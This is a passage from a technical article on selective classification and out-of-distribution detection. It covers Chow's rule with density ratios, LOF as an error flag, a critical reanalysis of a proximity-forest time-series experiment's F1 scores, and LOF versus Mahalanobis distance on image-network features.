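r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > ε₁

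The density no longer cancels, because the system compares two populations whose proportions vary from region to region. If π is zero, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, reached the same kind of rule with costs that add up to 1. Withholding an in-distribution answer costs c_in, answering a foreign input costs c_out, and a wrong in-distribution answer costs the remainder. The system should withhold its answer if

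(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − maxᵢ p_in(i|x)) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

Misclassification detection and OOD detection are the two extremes of this rule. When c_out = 0, it is Chow's rule for detecting misclassifications. When c_in + c_out = 1, wrong in-distribution answers carry no penalty, so OOD detection depends only on the density ratio.

In an example using the classes with means −1 and 1, 5 per cent of inputs are foreign and spread evenly between −10 and 10. The example uses ε₁ = 0.2, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0.

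| Input | Chance of error if in-distribution | p_out/p_in | Left-hand side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.51 | withhold |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.13 | answer |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.10 | answer |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 23 | 1.19 | withhold |

The system now withholds answers within about 0.73 of the boundary, where the data are dense, and beyond about 3.3 on either side, where they are sparse. No single threshold on density can pick out both regions. Franc and colleagues found a similar difference on synthetic data when they required a rule to accept at least 70 per cent of in-distribution inputs and at most 20 per cent of foreign ones. A rule using the density ratio alone had an error rate of 15.7 per cent on the accepted in-distribution inputs, and a rule combining it with the chance of error had a rate of 13.3 per cent. A rule using the chance of error alone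 couldn't meet both requirements.

Confidence can be a very poor guide to errors when inputs may belong to unknown classes. A classifier's probabilities have to add up to one over the classes it knows, so they don't include the chance that an input belongs to none of them. Narasimhan and colleagues consider inputs for which all the known classes are equally probable. With ten known classes, the top probability is 0.1 whether the chance that the input belongs to an unknown class is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

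An outlier score can supply only part of what is missing, because it contains no information about p_out. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that developers rarely have access to the foreign distribution. Ranking inputs by low p_in gives the same order as the density ratio if foreign inputs are spread evenly, as in the example, but it fails if they resemble ordinary inputs. If the foreign inputs were instead clustered tightly around 0, a system that withheld answers to inputs in the sparsest regions would answer nearly all the foreign ones.

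The available guarantees for neighbour-based detection rest on a similar assumption. In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, distances to nearest neighbours separate anomalies from normal data. They assume that the two never occur in the same place. Their proofs cover plain distances, not LOF.

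"Density ratio" has another meaning in this literature, unrelated to foreign inputs. In *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024) compare the data distribution with an idealised one on which a given classifier would do well. In the simplest version, the ratio is proportional to exp(−L(x)/λ), where L(x) is the expected loss on x and λ is a constant. The ratio therefore ranks inputs by expected loss, as Chow's rule does, rather than by rarity.

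### Scarce training data makes the probabilities unreliable

Density can also matter when every input is in-distribution, because a classifier has to estimate the class probabilities from examples. Suppose 70 per cent of inputs in a small region belong to class A and the rest to class B, and the classifier predicts whichever class is more common among the training examples there. Even the best possible classifier would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. This classifier's average error rate is 30.7 per cent with 25 training examples in the region, 36.5 per cent with five and 42 per cent with one.

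Having few examples also makes the classifier's confidence less reliable. With five examples, there is a 17 per cent chance that all of them belong to class A. A classifier that takes its confidence from their labels would then be certain of an answer that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. With 25 examples, the chance that all of them belong to class A is about 1 in 7,500. Two inputs can therefore have the same confidence but different chances of error, depending on how many examples that confidence is based on. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that LOF could add information that MSP lacks.

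The error that sparsity could add depends on the mix of classes in the region. If 99 per cent of inputs there belong to class A, a single training example is enough to keep the error rate at about 2 per cent, compared with an unavoidable 1 per cent.

Cannings, Berrett and Samworth (2017), in *Local nearest neighbour classification with applications to semi-supervised learning*, worked out where scarce data does the most harm to the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common class among the k training examples closest to an input. They studied its excess error, meaning the difference between its error rate and that of the best possible classifier. With n training examples and d features, under certain conditions on the data, the excess error is approximately

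B₁/k + B₂ · (k/n)^(4/d)

where B₁ and B₂ are constants that depend on the data near the boundary. The first term comes from having only k votes, and the second from neighbours that are too far away to be representative. The formula holds for five or more features if very remote inputs are rare enough. In other cases the largest part of the excess error may come from the tails, the sparse outer regions of the data.

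One of their examples has two features. The first lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability of class 1, so the boundary is at one half. The second can take any value, but large values are exponentially rare. Where the second feature is large, training examples are so scarce that an input's k nearest neighbours come from the whole range of the first feature. Because higher values of the first feature are more common, about two thirds of those neighbours belong to class 1. The classifier then predicts class 1 even for inputs that are more likely to belong to class 0.

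In this example, the excess error shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training examples, whereas n^(−2/3) is possible within any bounded region. A thousand times as much data would therefore reduce the excess error by a factor of at most about 32, compared with a possible 100 in a bounded region.

The sparse regions cause errors here because the boundary extends into them. In the Gaussian examples, the tails extend away from the boundary. An input at 4 may have its nearest neighbours at 3, but almost all of them belong to the right class, so the distance doesn't cause errors. An outlier score can't distinguish these two situations because it is calculated without the boundary's location.

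Cannings and colleagues use density to prevent such errors instead of flagging them. Their classifier uses fewer neighbours where data are sparse, which keeps those neighbours closer to the input. With two features, it uses about a quarter as many neighbours where the density is an eighth as high. They estimate the density from unlabelled data, which is often plentiful. A developer who finds that errors increase in sparse regions may likewise be able to improve the classifier as well as flag inputs there. However, the theorems apply only to nearest-neighbour classifiers, and a neural network may extrapolate into sparse regions better or worse than these do.

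### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty due to ambiguity aleatoric, and uncertainty due to having too few similar training examples epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. The 30 per cent error rate of the perfect classifier above is due to aleatoric uncertainty, and the additional errors with one or five examples are due to epistemic uncertainty.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) propose measuring lack of knowledge and ambiguity separately. After training a neural network, they fit one Gaussian distribution per class to the training examples in feature space. A low density under this model indicates a lack of knowledge, so they advise against trusting the network's answer at all. If the density is high, they measure ambiguity by the entropy of the softmax probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when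 one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable.

They tested the idea on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to which they had added ambiguous ones that could pass for several numbers. They used pictures of clothing as foreign inputs. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it could take any value on the clothing. Density separated digits from clothing, but clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities. When they trained on larger subsets of the digits, density rose while entropy stayed about the same, as the definitions imply.

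The overlap in density is a problem for misclassification detection, because a classifier is most likely to get the ambiguous digits wrong and density didn't separate them from the others. However, the training data contained many ambiguous digits. In a collection where such inputs are rare, they might well fall in the gaps between classes, like the elongated zero.

A second experiment used the network to select which digits people should label next, from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Selecting those with the lowest density brought the network to 70 per cent accuracy after 240 labels. When digits were selected by entropy, accuracy peaked at 50 per cent, because this method kept selecting ambiguous ones. Density is useful for choosing training examples because it ignores ambiguity, but ignoring ambiguity is a weakness in a score meant to find mistakes.

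The method also depends on the feature space. A network may map unfamiliar inputs to the same place as ordinary ones, which is known as feature collapse. Densities and distances in that space then can't distinguish the two. Mukhoti and colleagues counter this during training by limiting how much the network can stretch or compress the distances between inputs. Without such a limit, two older types of network assigned overlapping densities to images of digits and clothing. LOF computed on the same features would be vulnerable to the same problem.

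Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction to tell ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. This technique tests each class in turn and keeps it if the input, given that label, would not look too strange next to earlier examples. With two classes, they treat an input as ambiguous if both classes remain and as novel if neither does.

*probly* (2026), a library of methods for measuring uncertainty, includes Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which measures both density and softmax entropy. Because the method doesn't combine the two into a total, the library uses only softmax entropy, not density, to decide when to withhold an answer (selective prediction).

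### Conditions for a local outlier score

LOF should flag errors if the classes form separate clusters and the ambiguous inputs lie in the gaps between them. It should also help if the decision boundary runs into regions with few training examples, where it may catch errors made with high confidence. If some inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, LOF should flag those that lie far from the training examples.

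In each case, LOF flags the input only if it is also in a sparser place than its neighbours, which depends on the amount of data. Suppose the classes have means −3 and 3, the new input is at 0 and k = 20. With 1,000 training examples, the 20 nearest neighbours reach to about 0.95, where the data are more than five times denser than at 0, so LOF is clearly above 1. With a million examples, the 20 nearest neighbours all lie within about 0.002 of the input. The density hardly changes over that distance, so LOF stays close to 1 even though the gap is as empty as before relative to the rest of the data. The plain k-nearest-neighbour distance still shows the gap, since it is about 45 times larger at 0 than at a class mean. With a very large reference set, a larger k or the plain distance is therefore worth trying as well.

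LOF should fail when classes overlap in dense regions, and it can then do worse than guessing. This is likely with loan applicants, for example, if people with ordinary incomes and debts sometimes repay and sometimes don't. Rare inputs that all belong to one class will cause false alarms. LOF will also miss foreign inputs that resemble the training data and errors in regions that are evenly sparse.

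Errors can also come from the classifier itself. If it can draw only a straight boundary between two interlocking crescents, the boundary will cut through dense parts of both. Wrong training labels can also teach it to make mistakes in the middle of a cluster. Rabanser and Papernot studied the gap between a selective classifier and one that accepts all its right answers first. They split the gap into contributions from five sources: ambiguous inputs, a model that is too simple, a poor ranking of the answers, small samples, and practical problems such as a change in the data. They found that ambiguous inputs and overly simple models can account for substantial gaps, which no outlier score would remove.

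## Time series: the 64-dataset experiment and what its scores can show

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heartbeat trace or a building's hourly power use. KevinMoonLab's researchers, who developed the *PF-GAP* software package for classifying time series, directly tested whether LOF flags the series a classifier gets wrong. They compared outliers with mistakes on 64 datasets and presented the results at the 2025 IntelliSys conference. Their scores showed an almost perfect match when they measured distances with their own classifier, and a weaker match with nine standard distance measures. But those scores could be nearly as high even if LOF had caught no mistakes.

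### Proximity forests

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, for example whether an applicant's income is above 30,000 euros. Each series of tests ends in a leaf, and the input gets the class of the training examples in that leaf. A random forest takes a vote among many such trees. In a time series, the features are the values at particular moments, so a heartbeat that starts slightly later differs in all of them. According to *The Generalized Proximity Forest* (Shaw, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, random forests generally do poorly on raw time series because they are sensitive to small changes like this.

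A proximity forest sorts series by resemblance. At each branching point, the program picks one random training series from each class as an exemplar and sends every other series down the branch of the exemplar it most resembles. The program tries several random sets of exemplars and keeps the one that separates the classes best. It keeps splitting until each leaf contains training series of only one class.

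The original design includes nine ways to measure how similar two series are. Euclidean distance compares them moment by moment. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first stretches or compresses them in time, so two heartbeats with the same shape but different timing count as close. Three variants of DTW penalise large shifts in time, compare slopes instead of values, or do both. The remaining four look for long stretches that the series have in common, or measure how much editing it takes to turn one series into the other.

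### From shared leaves to a distance

A trained forest also provides a measure of similarity between examples, called forest proximity. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined it as the share of trees in which two examples reach the same leaf. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, point out a flaw in this definition. Trees keep splitting until each leaf contains only one class, so two training examples of different classes can never share a leaf in a tree that trained on both. The classes therefore look further apart than they would if the forest had not trained on those examples.

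Their alternative, the GAP proximity, requires each tree to train on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37 per cent of the examples. The original proximity forest had no such sampling, so the team added it. The proximity P(i, j) from series i to series j uses only the trees that did not train on i. In each of these trees, j scores 1/m if it is one of the m training series in i's leaf, and 0 otherwise. A series that appears twice in the sample counts twice. P(i, j) is the average of j's scores over these trees.

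Suppose four trees did not train on series A. A shares its leaf with only B in the first tree, with B and C in the second and third, and with D, E and F in the fourth.

| Training series | Class | Proximity from A | Distance, (1 − P)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | (1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 0.25 | 0.56 |
| D, E and F | 2 | (1/3)/4 = 0.083 each | 0.84 each |

The proximities from A add up to one. Those to examples in class 1 add up to 0.75, which is also the share of the four trees that vote for class 1. Rhodes and colleagues proved that a vote weighted by GAP proximities always gives the forest's prediction for examples its trees have not seen.

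LOF needs distances, so the team converted each proximity P into the distance (1 − P)². The last column of the table shows the result.

### The experiment and its results

The datasets come from *The UCR Time Series Classification Archive*, which Dau, Keogh and colleagues (2018) maintain for comparing classifiers. The team used only the training part of each dataset, not the test part. Many of the training parts are small. GunPoint's has 50 series and Beef's has 30.

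For each dataset, the team trained a proximity forest and computed LOF from the forest distance with k = 5. For each of the nine standard distances, it computed LOF the same way but used a classifier that labelled each series by its single nearest neighbour under that distance. Each distance was therefore paired with a different classifier with its own set of errors.

The team wanted a series to be an outlier if, and only if, the classifier got it wrong. It measured the match with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The forest distance had the highest F1 on 57 of the 64 datasets. On the other seven it tied with at least one rival at 1.0. These are some of the results:

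| Dataset | Forest distance | Euclidean | DTW | Best of the nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| ArrowHead | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| SwedishLeaf | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ECG5000 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Coffee | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

The team concluded that the forest's mistakes and its outliers are strongly connected, and that the connection appears stronger than for the nearest-neighbour classifiers. In an earlier version of the paper, which used three datasets chosen because they were small and fairly easy to classify, the team had called the connection only "possible".

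The team names several limits. Proximity forests are usually more accurate than nearest-neighbour classifiers, which may have raised the forests' F1, though even a weak classifier can get a high F1 if LOF flags its mistakes. The team chose to square 1 − P, and another formula might give better or worse results. With few trees, a given series is also more likely to be used to train every tree, which leaves none for calculating its proximities.

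The earlier version gives another reason for caution. Much of the success probably comes from the forest distance using class labels, which the nine rival distances ignore. The same version shows how much labels help. When a clustering program sorted the GunPoint series into two groups by forest distance, the groups matched the two classes perfectly, compared with 74 per cent for the best rival distance. A series' own label cannot affect the proximities from that series, because they come only from trees that did not train on it. But the label can affect the proximities from other series, which LOF also uses.

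### A high F1 without catching any errors

The calculations from here on are not the team's. They use its published scores and the error rates in the archive.

F1 depends on which outcome counts as a success. The team chose a right answer that LOF does not flag. If U is the number of such answers, then

F1 = 2U / (2U + missed errors + false alarms)

A caught error appears nowhere in this formula. It helps only by not being a missed error. When most answers are right, U is large and F1 is high whatever LOF does. If a classifier's accuracy is a and LOF flags nothing, there are no false alarms, every error is a missed error, and

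F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

This is 0.89 at an accuracy of 80 per cent, 0.974 at 95 per cent and 0.995 at 99 per cent.

A useful alarm can even score lower than no alarm. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 series right, and LOF flags ten series, including all five errors. Reviewing those ten would catch every error. But U is 90 and there are five false alarms, so F1 is 180/185, or 0.973, slightly lower than for flagging nothing. If caught errors counted as the successes instead, this alarm would have an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0 for flagging nothing.

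In general, flagging raises the team's F1 only if the share of errors among the flagged series is more than 1/(1 + a), which is always at least half. In many settings an operator would accept an alarm that is right one time in five, but such an alarm would lower the team's F1.

### The Euclidean distance against flagging nothing

Dau and colleagues list, for many datasets, the error rate of a Euclidean nearest-neighbour classifier that labels each training series by its nearest neighbour among the other training series. We can use these rates to calculate the F1 for flagging nothing and compare it with the F1 the team reported for LOF.

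| Dataset | Error rate | F1 if nothing is flagged | F1 with LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 50% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup | 20% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| BME | 10% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| ArrowHead | 8.3% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| ECG5000 | 6.6% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 6.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GunPointAgeSpan | 5.2% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 4.5% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GunPoint | 4.0% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
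| Mallat | 1.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Coffee | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LOF never scored higher than a baseline that flags nothing on these 11 datasets. The classifier made no errors on Coffee, so the perfect score there means only that LOF raised no false alarms.

Two of the datasets are small enough to work out what LOF must have flagged. On Beef, the classifier got 15 series right and 15 wrong. An F1 that rounds to 0.51 is possible only if LOF flagged either six right answers and four wrong ones, or five right answers and one wrong one. Flagging series at random would have done at least as well on average, since half the answers were wrong.

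On GunPoint, the classifier got 2 of 50 series wrong. An F1 of 0.87 means that LOF flagged either both errors and 11 correctly classified series, or one error and 10 correctly classified series. The same number of random flags would catch about half an error on average, so LOF may have done better than chance, though two errors are too few to be sure. Its F1 is still far below the 0.98 for flagging nothing, which shows that F1 scores in this experiment aren't evidence for or against LOF.

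### Series the forest had already seen

The forest's F1 of 0.97 on Beef doesn't show whether LOF detected any errors, because different outcomes give the same score. F1 is 0.97 if the forest got 28 of the 30 series right and LOF flagged nothing (56/58). It is also 0.97 if the forest got only 15 right and LOF caught 14 of the 15 errors without a false alarm (30/31), or if the forest got all 30 right and LOF raised two false alarms (56/58).

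The likely explanation depends on how the team obtained the forest's predictions. A tree that keeps splitting until its leaves are pure will almost always classify the series it trained on correctly. Each series is in the training sample of about 63 per cent of the trees, so those trees usually provide a majority for the right class. A forest that lets all its trees vote on its own training data will therefore appear to make very few mistakes. To measure how well it handles unfamiliar series, one has to count, for each series, only the votes of trees that did not train on it.

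One of the 64 datasets, Fungi, can distinguish the two procedures because its training part has only one series per class. A tree that did not train on a series has no other example of its class, so it can't predict that class. If only such trees had voted, the forest would have got every series wrong, and U and F1 would both be zero whatever LOF flagged. The Euclidean classifier has the same problem, and Dau and colleagues give its error rate on these series as 100 per cent.

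Fungi is not among the seven ties, so the forest distance must have had the sole highest F1 there, and that F1 must have been above zero. The forest therefore got at least one Fungi series right, which is possible only if the vote included trees trained on that series.

The forest classified series it had been trained on, but the nearest-neighbour classifiers seem to have had to classify each series from the others. A training series is its own nearest neighbour, so a classifier that allowed such matches would have got all 30 Beef series right. F1 would then be 0.50 if LOF left ten of them unflagged and 0.54 if it left eleven, so it could not be the 0.51 that the team reports for the Euclidean distance. The forest's advantage alone could explain most of the difference in F1.

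The forest's results on larger datasets also fit this explanation. ECG5000 has 500 training series, and the Euclidean classifier got 33 of them wrong. For F1 to round to 1.0, the forest's missed errors and false alarms can total at most four. Either the forest made very few mistakes, or LOF picked out its mistakes almost exactly. The second would be surprising, because some mistakes should come from overlapping classes, and LOF wouldn't be expected to flag those. It would be even more surprising across many datasets, and the forest distance scored 0.97 or higher on many of them.

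### Why LOF can hardly exceed 1.56 with this distance

The forest distance also limits how many series LOF can flag. The proximities from a series add up to one, so its fifth-largest proximity is at most 0.2. The distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour is therefore at least (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and no distance can be greater than 1.

A reachability distance is never less than the neighbour's k-distance, so with k = 5 all reachability distances lie between 0.64 and 1. All local densities therefore lie between 1 and 1/0.64, or 1.56. LOF is a ratio of these densities, so it can't be more than 1.56 either.

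The earlier version of the paper gives k but not the threshold above which a series counted as an outlier. KevinMoonLab's demonstration files require scikit-learn, whose default threshold is 1.5. If the experiment used this default, LOF could flag a series only under narrow conditions. The series' own average reachability distance had to be above 0.96, and the average density of its neighbours had to be above 1.5. In the Beef dataset, a stray series that shared leaves equally with all 29 others would score at most 1.46.

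LOF has even less room to vary when leaves are large. If a typical leaf holds 50 training series, most proximities are around 0.02 and most distances around 0.96. If no series in the reference set has a fifth-largest proximity above 0.02, LOF can't exceed 1.04. The nine standard distances put no such limit on LOF, so at the same threshold it can flag many more series with them, and each false alarm lowers F1.

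The limit of 1.56 applies if the team used the proximities as they are. But P(i, j) usually differs from P(j, i), and the team says it considers symmetric distances suitable. If it averaged the two proximities, the limit would be higher. As an extreme case, suppose five other series each have a proximity of 1 to a given series, which has a proximity of 0.2 to each of them. The averages are 0.6, the distances are 0.16, and the limit on LOF rises to 6.25. But averaging doesn't change the total of all the proximities, so the proximities from a series still add up to one on average, and most LOF values are likely to stay close to 1.

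As with distances in many dimensions, these limits restrict how many inputs LOF flags but not how it ranks them, so LOF could still separate mistakes from right answers at a lower threshold.

### What LOF measures inside a forest

A hypothetical training set made up of groups of six series can illustrate which mistakes LOF could find. In every tree, the members of a group share a leaf that contains no other training series. Each member then has a proximity of 0.2 to each of the other five, and a density of 1.56. The table shows how the LOF score of a new series depends on which leaves it lands in.

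| Where the trees send the new series | Proximity to each member | Distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the same group | 1/6 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Half to each of two groups | 1/12 | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| Evenly to ten groups | 1/60 | 0.97 | 1.51 |

LOF rises as the trees disagree about where the series belongs. That makes it a reasonable warning sign, because such disagreement often goes with mistakes. But the forest's vote share, its counterpart of maximum softmax probability (MSP), already measures disagreement about the class. If the two groups in the second row belong to different classes, the vote is split evenly, and we can tell that the answer is doubtful without computing LOF.

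LOF differs from the vote share when several groups belong to the same class. If both groups in the second row belong to one class, all trees vote for it and the vote share is 1.0, but LOF is still 1.31. That LOF score could be a false alarm about an unusual member of the class, or a useful warning that the series resembles nothing in the training data and the trees agree only by accident. If every tree sends the series to a single group of the wrong class, the vote share is 1.0 and LOF is only 1.09, so neither score flags the error.

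LOF with an ordinary distance depends only on the data, but with the forest distance it also depends on what the classifier has learned, including how finely the trees divide each class. A good result would therefore be evidence for LOF with the forest distance, but it wouldn't show that LOF with Euclidean or DTW distances finds mistakes.

### A held-out test

A much better experiment would use the test parts of the same datasets. It would train the forest on the training series, classify the test series, compute each test series' LOF against the training series, and use AUROC to measure how well LOF ranks wrong answers above right ones. The forest's mistakes would be real ones because no tree has trained on a test series, and AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. KevinMoonLab's software can already output the proximities between test and training series, so the experiment needs little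 new code.

For many datasets, the test part also has far more mistakes to study. The table uses the Euclidean nearest-neighbour classifier, for which Dau and colleagues list both error rates. The chance-variation columns give the standard error of AUROC for an uninformative score.

| Dataset | Training errors | Chance variation | Test errors | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | 2 of 50 | 0.21 | 13 of 150 | 0.08 |
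| ArrowHead | 3 of 36 | 0.18 | 35 of 175 | 0.05 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 3 of 67 | 0.17 | 46 of 1,029 | 0.04 |

On GunPoint's training part, an uninformative score could easily reach an AUROC of 0.7 by chance. On the test part, 0.7 would be more than two standard errors above guessing. When a classifier is more accurate, it makes fewer mistakes and chance affects the AUROC more, which is a reason to look at many datasets together. Dau and colleagues recommend using the whole archive, because researchers who pick their datasets can make a weak method look good. They also warn that trivial changes to a method can easily produce wins on some of the archive's datasets and losses on others, so a modest average advantage for LOF would need careful statistical analysis.

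The comparison should include the forest's own vote share for the predicted class. Rhodes and colleagues showed that this share is the sum of a series' proximities to the training series of that class, so it can be computed from the same proximities as LOF. Both scores depend on the number of trees. Shaw and colleagues used forests of 11 trees in several of their experiments. In a forest that small, a training series has on average only four trees that did not train on it, and about 1 series in 150 has none. A test series can use all 11 trees, but its vote share can take only a few values, so many series will tie. A forest of several hundred trees would test both scores more fairly.

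An AUROC near 0.5 on the test series would mean the high F1 scores came from classifying familiar data. LOF would be worth computing if series with high LOF were misclassified more often than series with low LOF and the same vote share.

Even that result would apply to the proximity forest, which Shaw and colleagues say newer methods, including the ROCKET family, have largely surpassed in accuracy. They also describe how to build a proximity forest around any trained classifier, by treating two inputs as close when the classifier gives them similar class probabilities. They use it to fill in missing values. One weakness of using it for LOF is that two series with the same confident prediction would be almost no distance apart, however different the series themselves were.

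## Images: foreign inputs are easier to find than mistakes

An image classifier turns a photograph into a vector of features before it computes the class values. ResNet-101, a common image network, produces a vector of 2,048 features. Researchers have used LOF with image networks to look for foreign images, and it worked well on some collections and poorly on others. The evidence on mistakes comes mainly from related scores, which use other measures of distance or density in feature space.

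### LOF on a network's features

A common distance score for image networks is the Mahalanobis distance. It treats the training images of each class i as a Gaussian cloud with mean μᵢ. A covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For an input with features z, the score is

minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, after rescaling each direction by how much the training data vary along it. A difference of 1 adds little to the distance in a direction where ordinary images differ by 10, but a lot in one where they differ by 0.1.

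Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ, while LOF does not. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, doubted that developers can estimate Σ well enough. With 2,048 features, Σ contains about 2.1 million separate numbers, and developers commonly have only 1,000 to 2,000 images per class.

In a simulation comparing the two scores, two training classes and one foreign group were each a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.50, while LOF stayed above 0.80. The Mahalanobis distance failed because there were too few points to fit its Gaussian model, even though that model suited the data. LOF still ranked the inputs usefully, although its values should all lie close to 1 in so many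 dimensions.

Szyc and colleagues then replaced the Mahalanobis distance with LOF in an existing detector for real networks. The detector computes a score at each layer of the network and takes a weighted sum of the scores. They tuned the weights on examples of foreign images. They used k = 20 and found that the choice of k hardly mattered with collections this large. A second version compared each image only with training images of the class the network had predicted. It also used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, instead of straight-line distance.

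The ordinary images came from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand object classes. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing these images from foreign ones.

| Ordinary images (network) | Foreign images | Mahalanobis | LOF | LOF per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-101) | CIFAR-100, small photographs in a hundred other classes | 0.905 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
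| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-101) | SVHN, house numbers | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-101) | Objects of unknown classes | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.923 |
| ImageNet (EfficientNet-B3) | Objects of unknown classes | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.954 |

LOF's clearest advantage was on CIFAR-100. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the ordinary images, the per-class version flagged 66 per cent of the foreign ones, plain LOF 64 per cent and the Mahalanobis distance 54 per cent. But on ImageNet, the per-class version did worse than plain LOF. It also used a different distance measure, so the results don't show whether that or scoring by class caused the differences. Most of the ImageNet tests used only the first 50 classes as ordinary images.

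None of these figures measures how well LOF finds mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 94.79 per cent, which means about 521 errors in 10,000 test images. The test counted those 521 as ordinary, so LOF got credit for giving them low values. The AUROC is a weighted average over right and wrong answers:

0.932 = 0.948 × (AUROC of foreign images against right answers) + 0.052 × (AUROC of foreign images against errors)

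An overall AUROC of 0.932 is possible whether LOF detects errors very well or ranks them in exactly the wrong order. If every error had a higher LOF than every foreign image, the AUROC for foreign images against errors would be 0, and the AUROC for foreign images against correctly classified images would have to be 0.983. LOF would then be an excellent detector of errors. The overall AUROC could also be 0.932 if LOF ranked errors in the wrong order, with the lowest values of all. The same two AUROCs would then be 1 and 0.928.

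LOF did much worse in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019). The networks listed every kind of object in a photograph, so one image could have several labels. The foreign images showed 20 kinds of object for which the networks had no label. With k = 20, LOF had an AUROC of 0.68 on one image collection and 0.70 on the other. The largest logit, the highest of the class values zᵢ before softmax, reached 0.91 and 0.90. LOF may have done worse because photographs with many mixtures of objects don't form the compact groups it relies on, but the experiment didn't test this.

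### Why a foreign image can look ordinary

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that better distance measures can't solve the problem, because a network learns only the features that help it distinguish its training classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training didn't require it to tell dogs from cats, and the two largely overlapped in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. The same overlap would affect LOF if it used these features.

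Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images to estimate how much information the features contain. No real detector has this advantage, since the foreign images are unknown beforehand. Even so, the classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly when the foreign images resembled ImageNet's. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as the lowest that any score using these features could reach, although a more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better.

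Features that don't help distinguish foreign images from ordinary ones are a second obstacle. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated one set of foreign images from the ordinary ones, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. LOF with the straight-line distance also gives weight to every feature that varies, whether or not it helps detection.

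Larger networks reduce both problems slowly. Even with the largest network in the study, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier had an error of more than 5 per cent on images of unfamiliar ImageNet-like objects. All six practical detectors did worse than that classifier. They included the Mahalanobis distance and MSP, but not LOF.

A more accurate estimate of density doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking inputs by their true density among ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean of the ordinary inputs far to the left gives 0.92, the best possible value, because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie. Li and colleagues also deliberately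 worsened a Gaussian model of ImageNet features, and it got steadily better at detecting foreign images.

Scores that use class probabilities have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network may reasonably be unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used the confidence scores to distinguish such photographs from images of unfamiliar objects, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

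Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in classifiers with hundreds of classes. Softmax spreads the probability over classes that look alike, so an ordinary picture can get a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine. They therefore used the largest logit instead, which raised the average AUROC for detecting foreign images from 0.76 to 0.86 for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene.

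### The ranking reverses on ordinary images

A classifier is likely to get a picture wrong if its exact class is hard to determine. The picture's low MSP is then useful for finding mistakes, but it is a false alarm when the task is to find foreign images. Scores that ignore ambiguity should therefore be better than MSP at finding foreign images and worse at finding mistakes.

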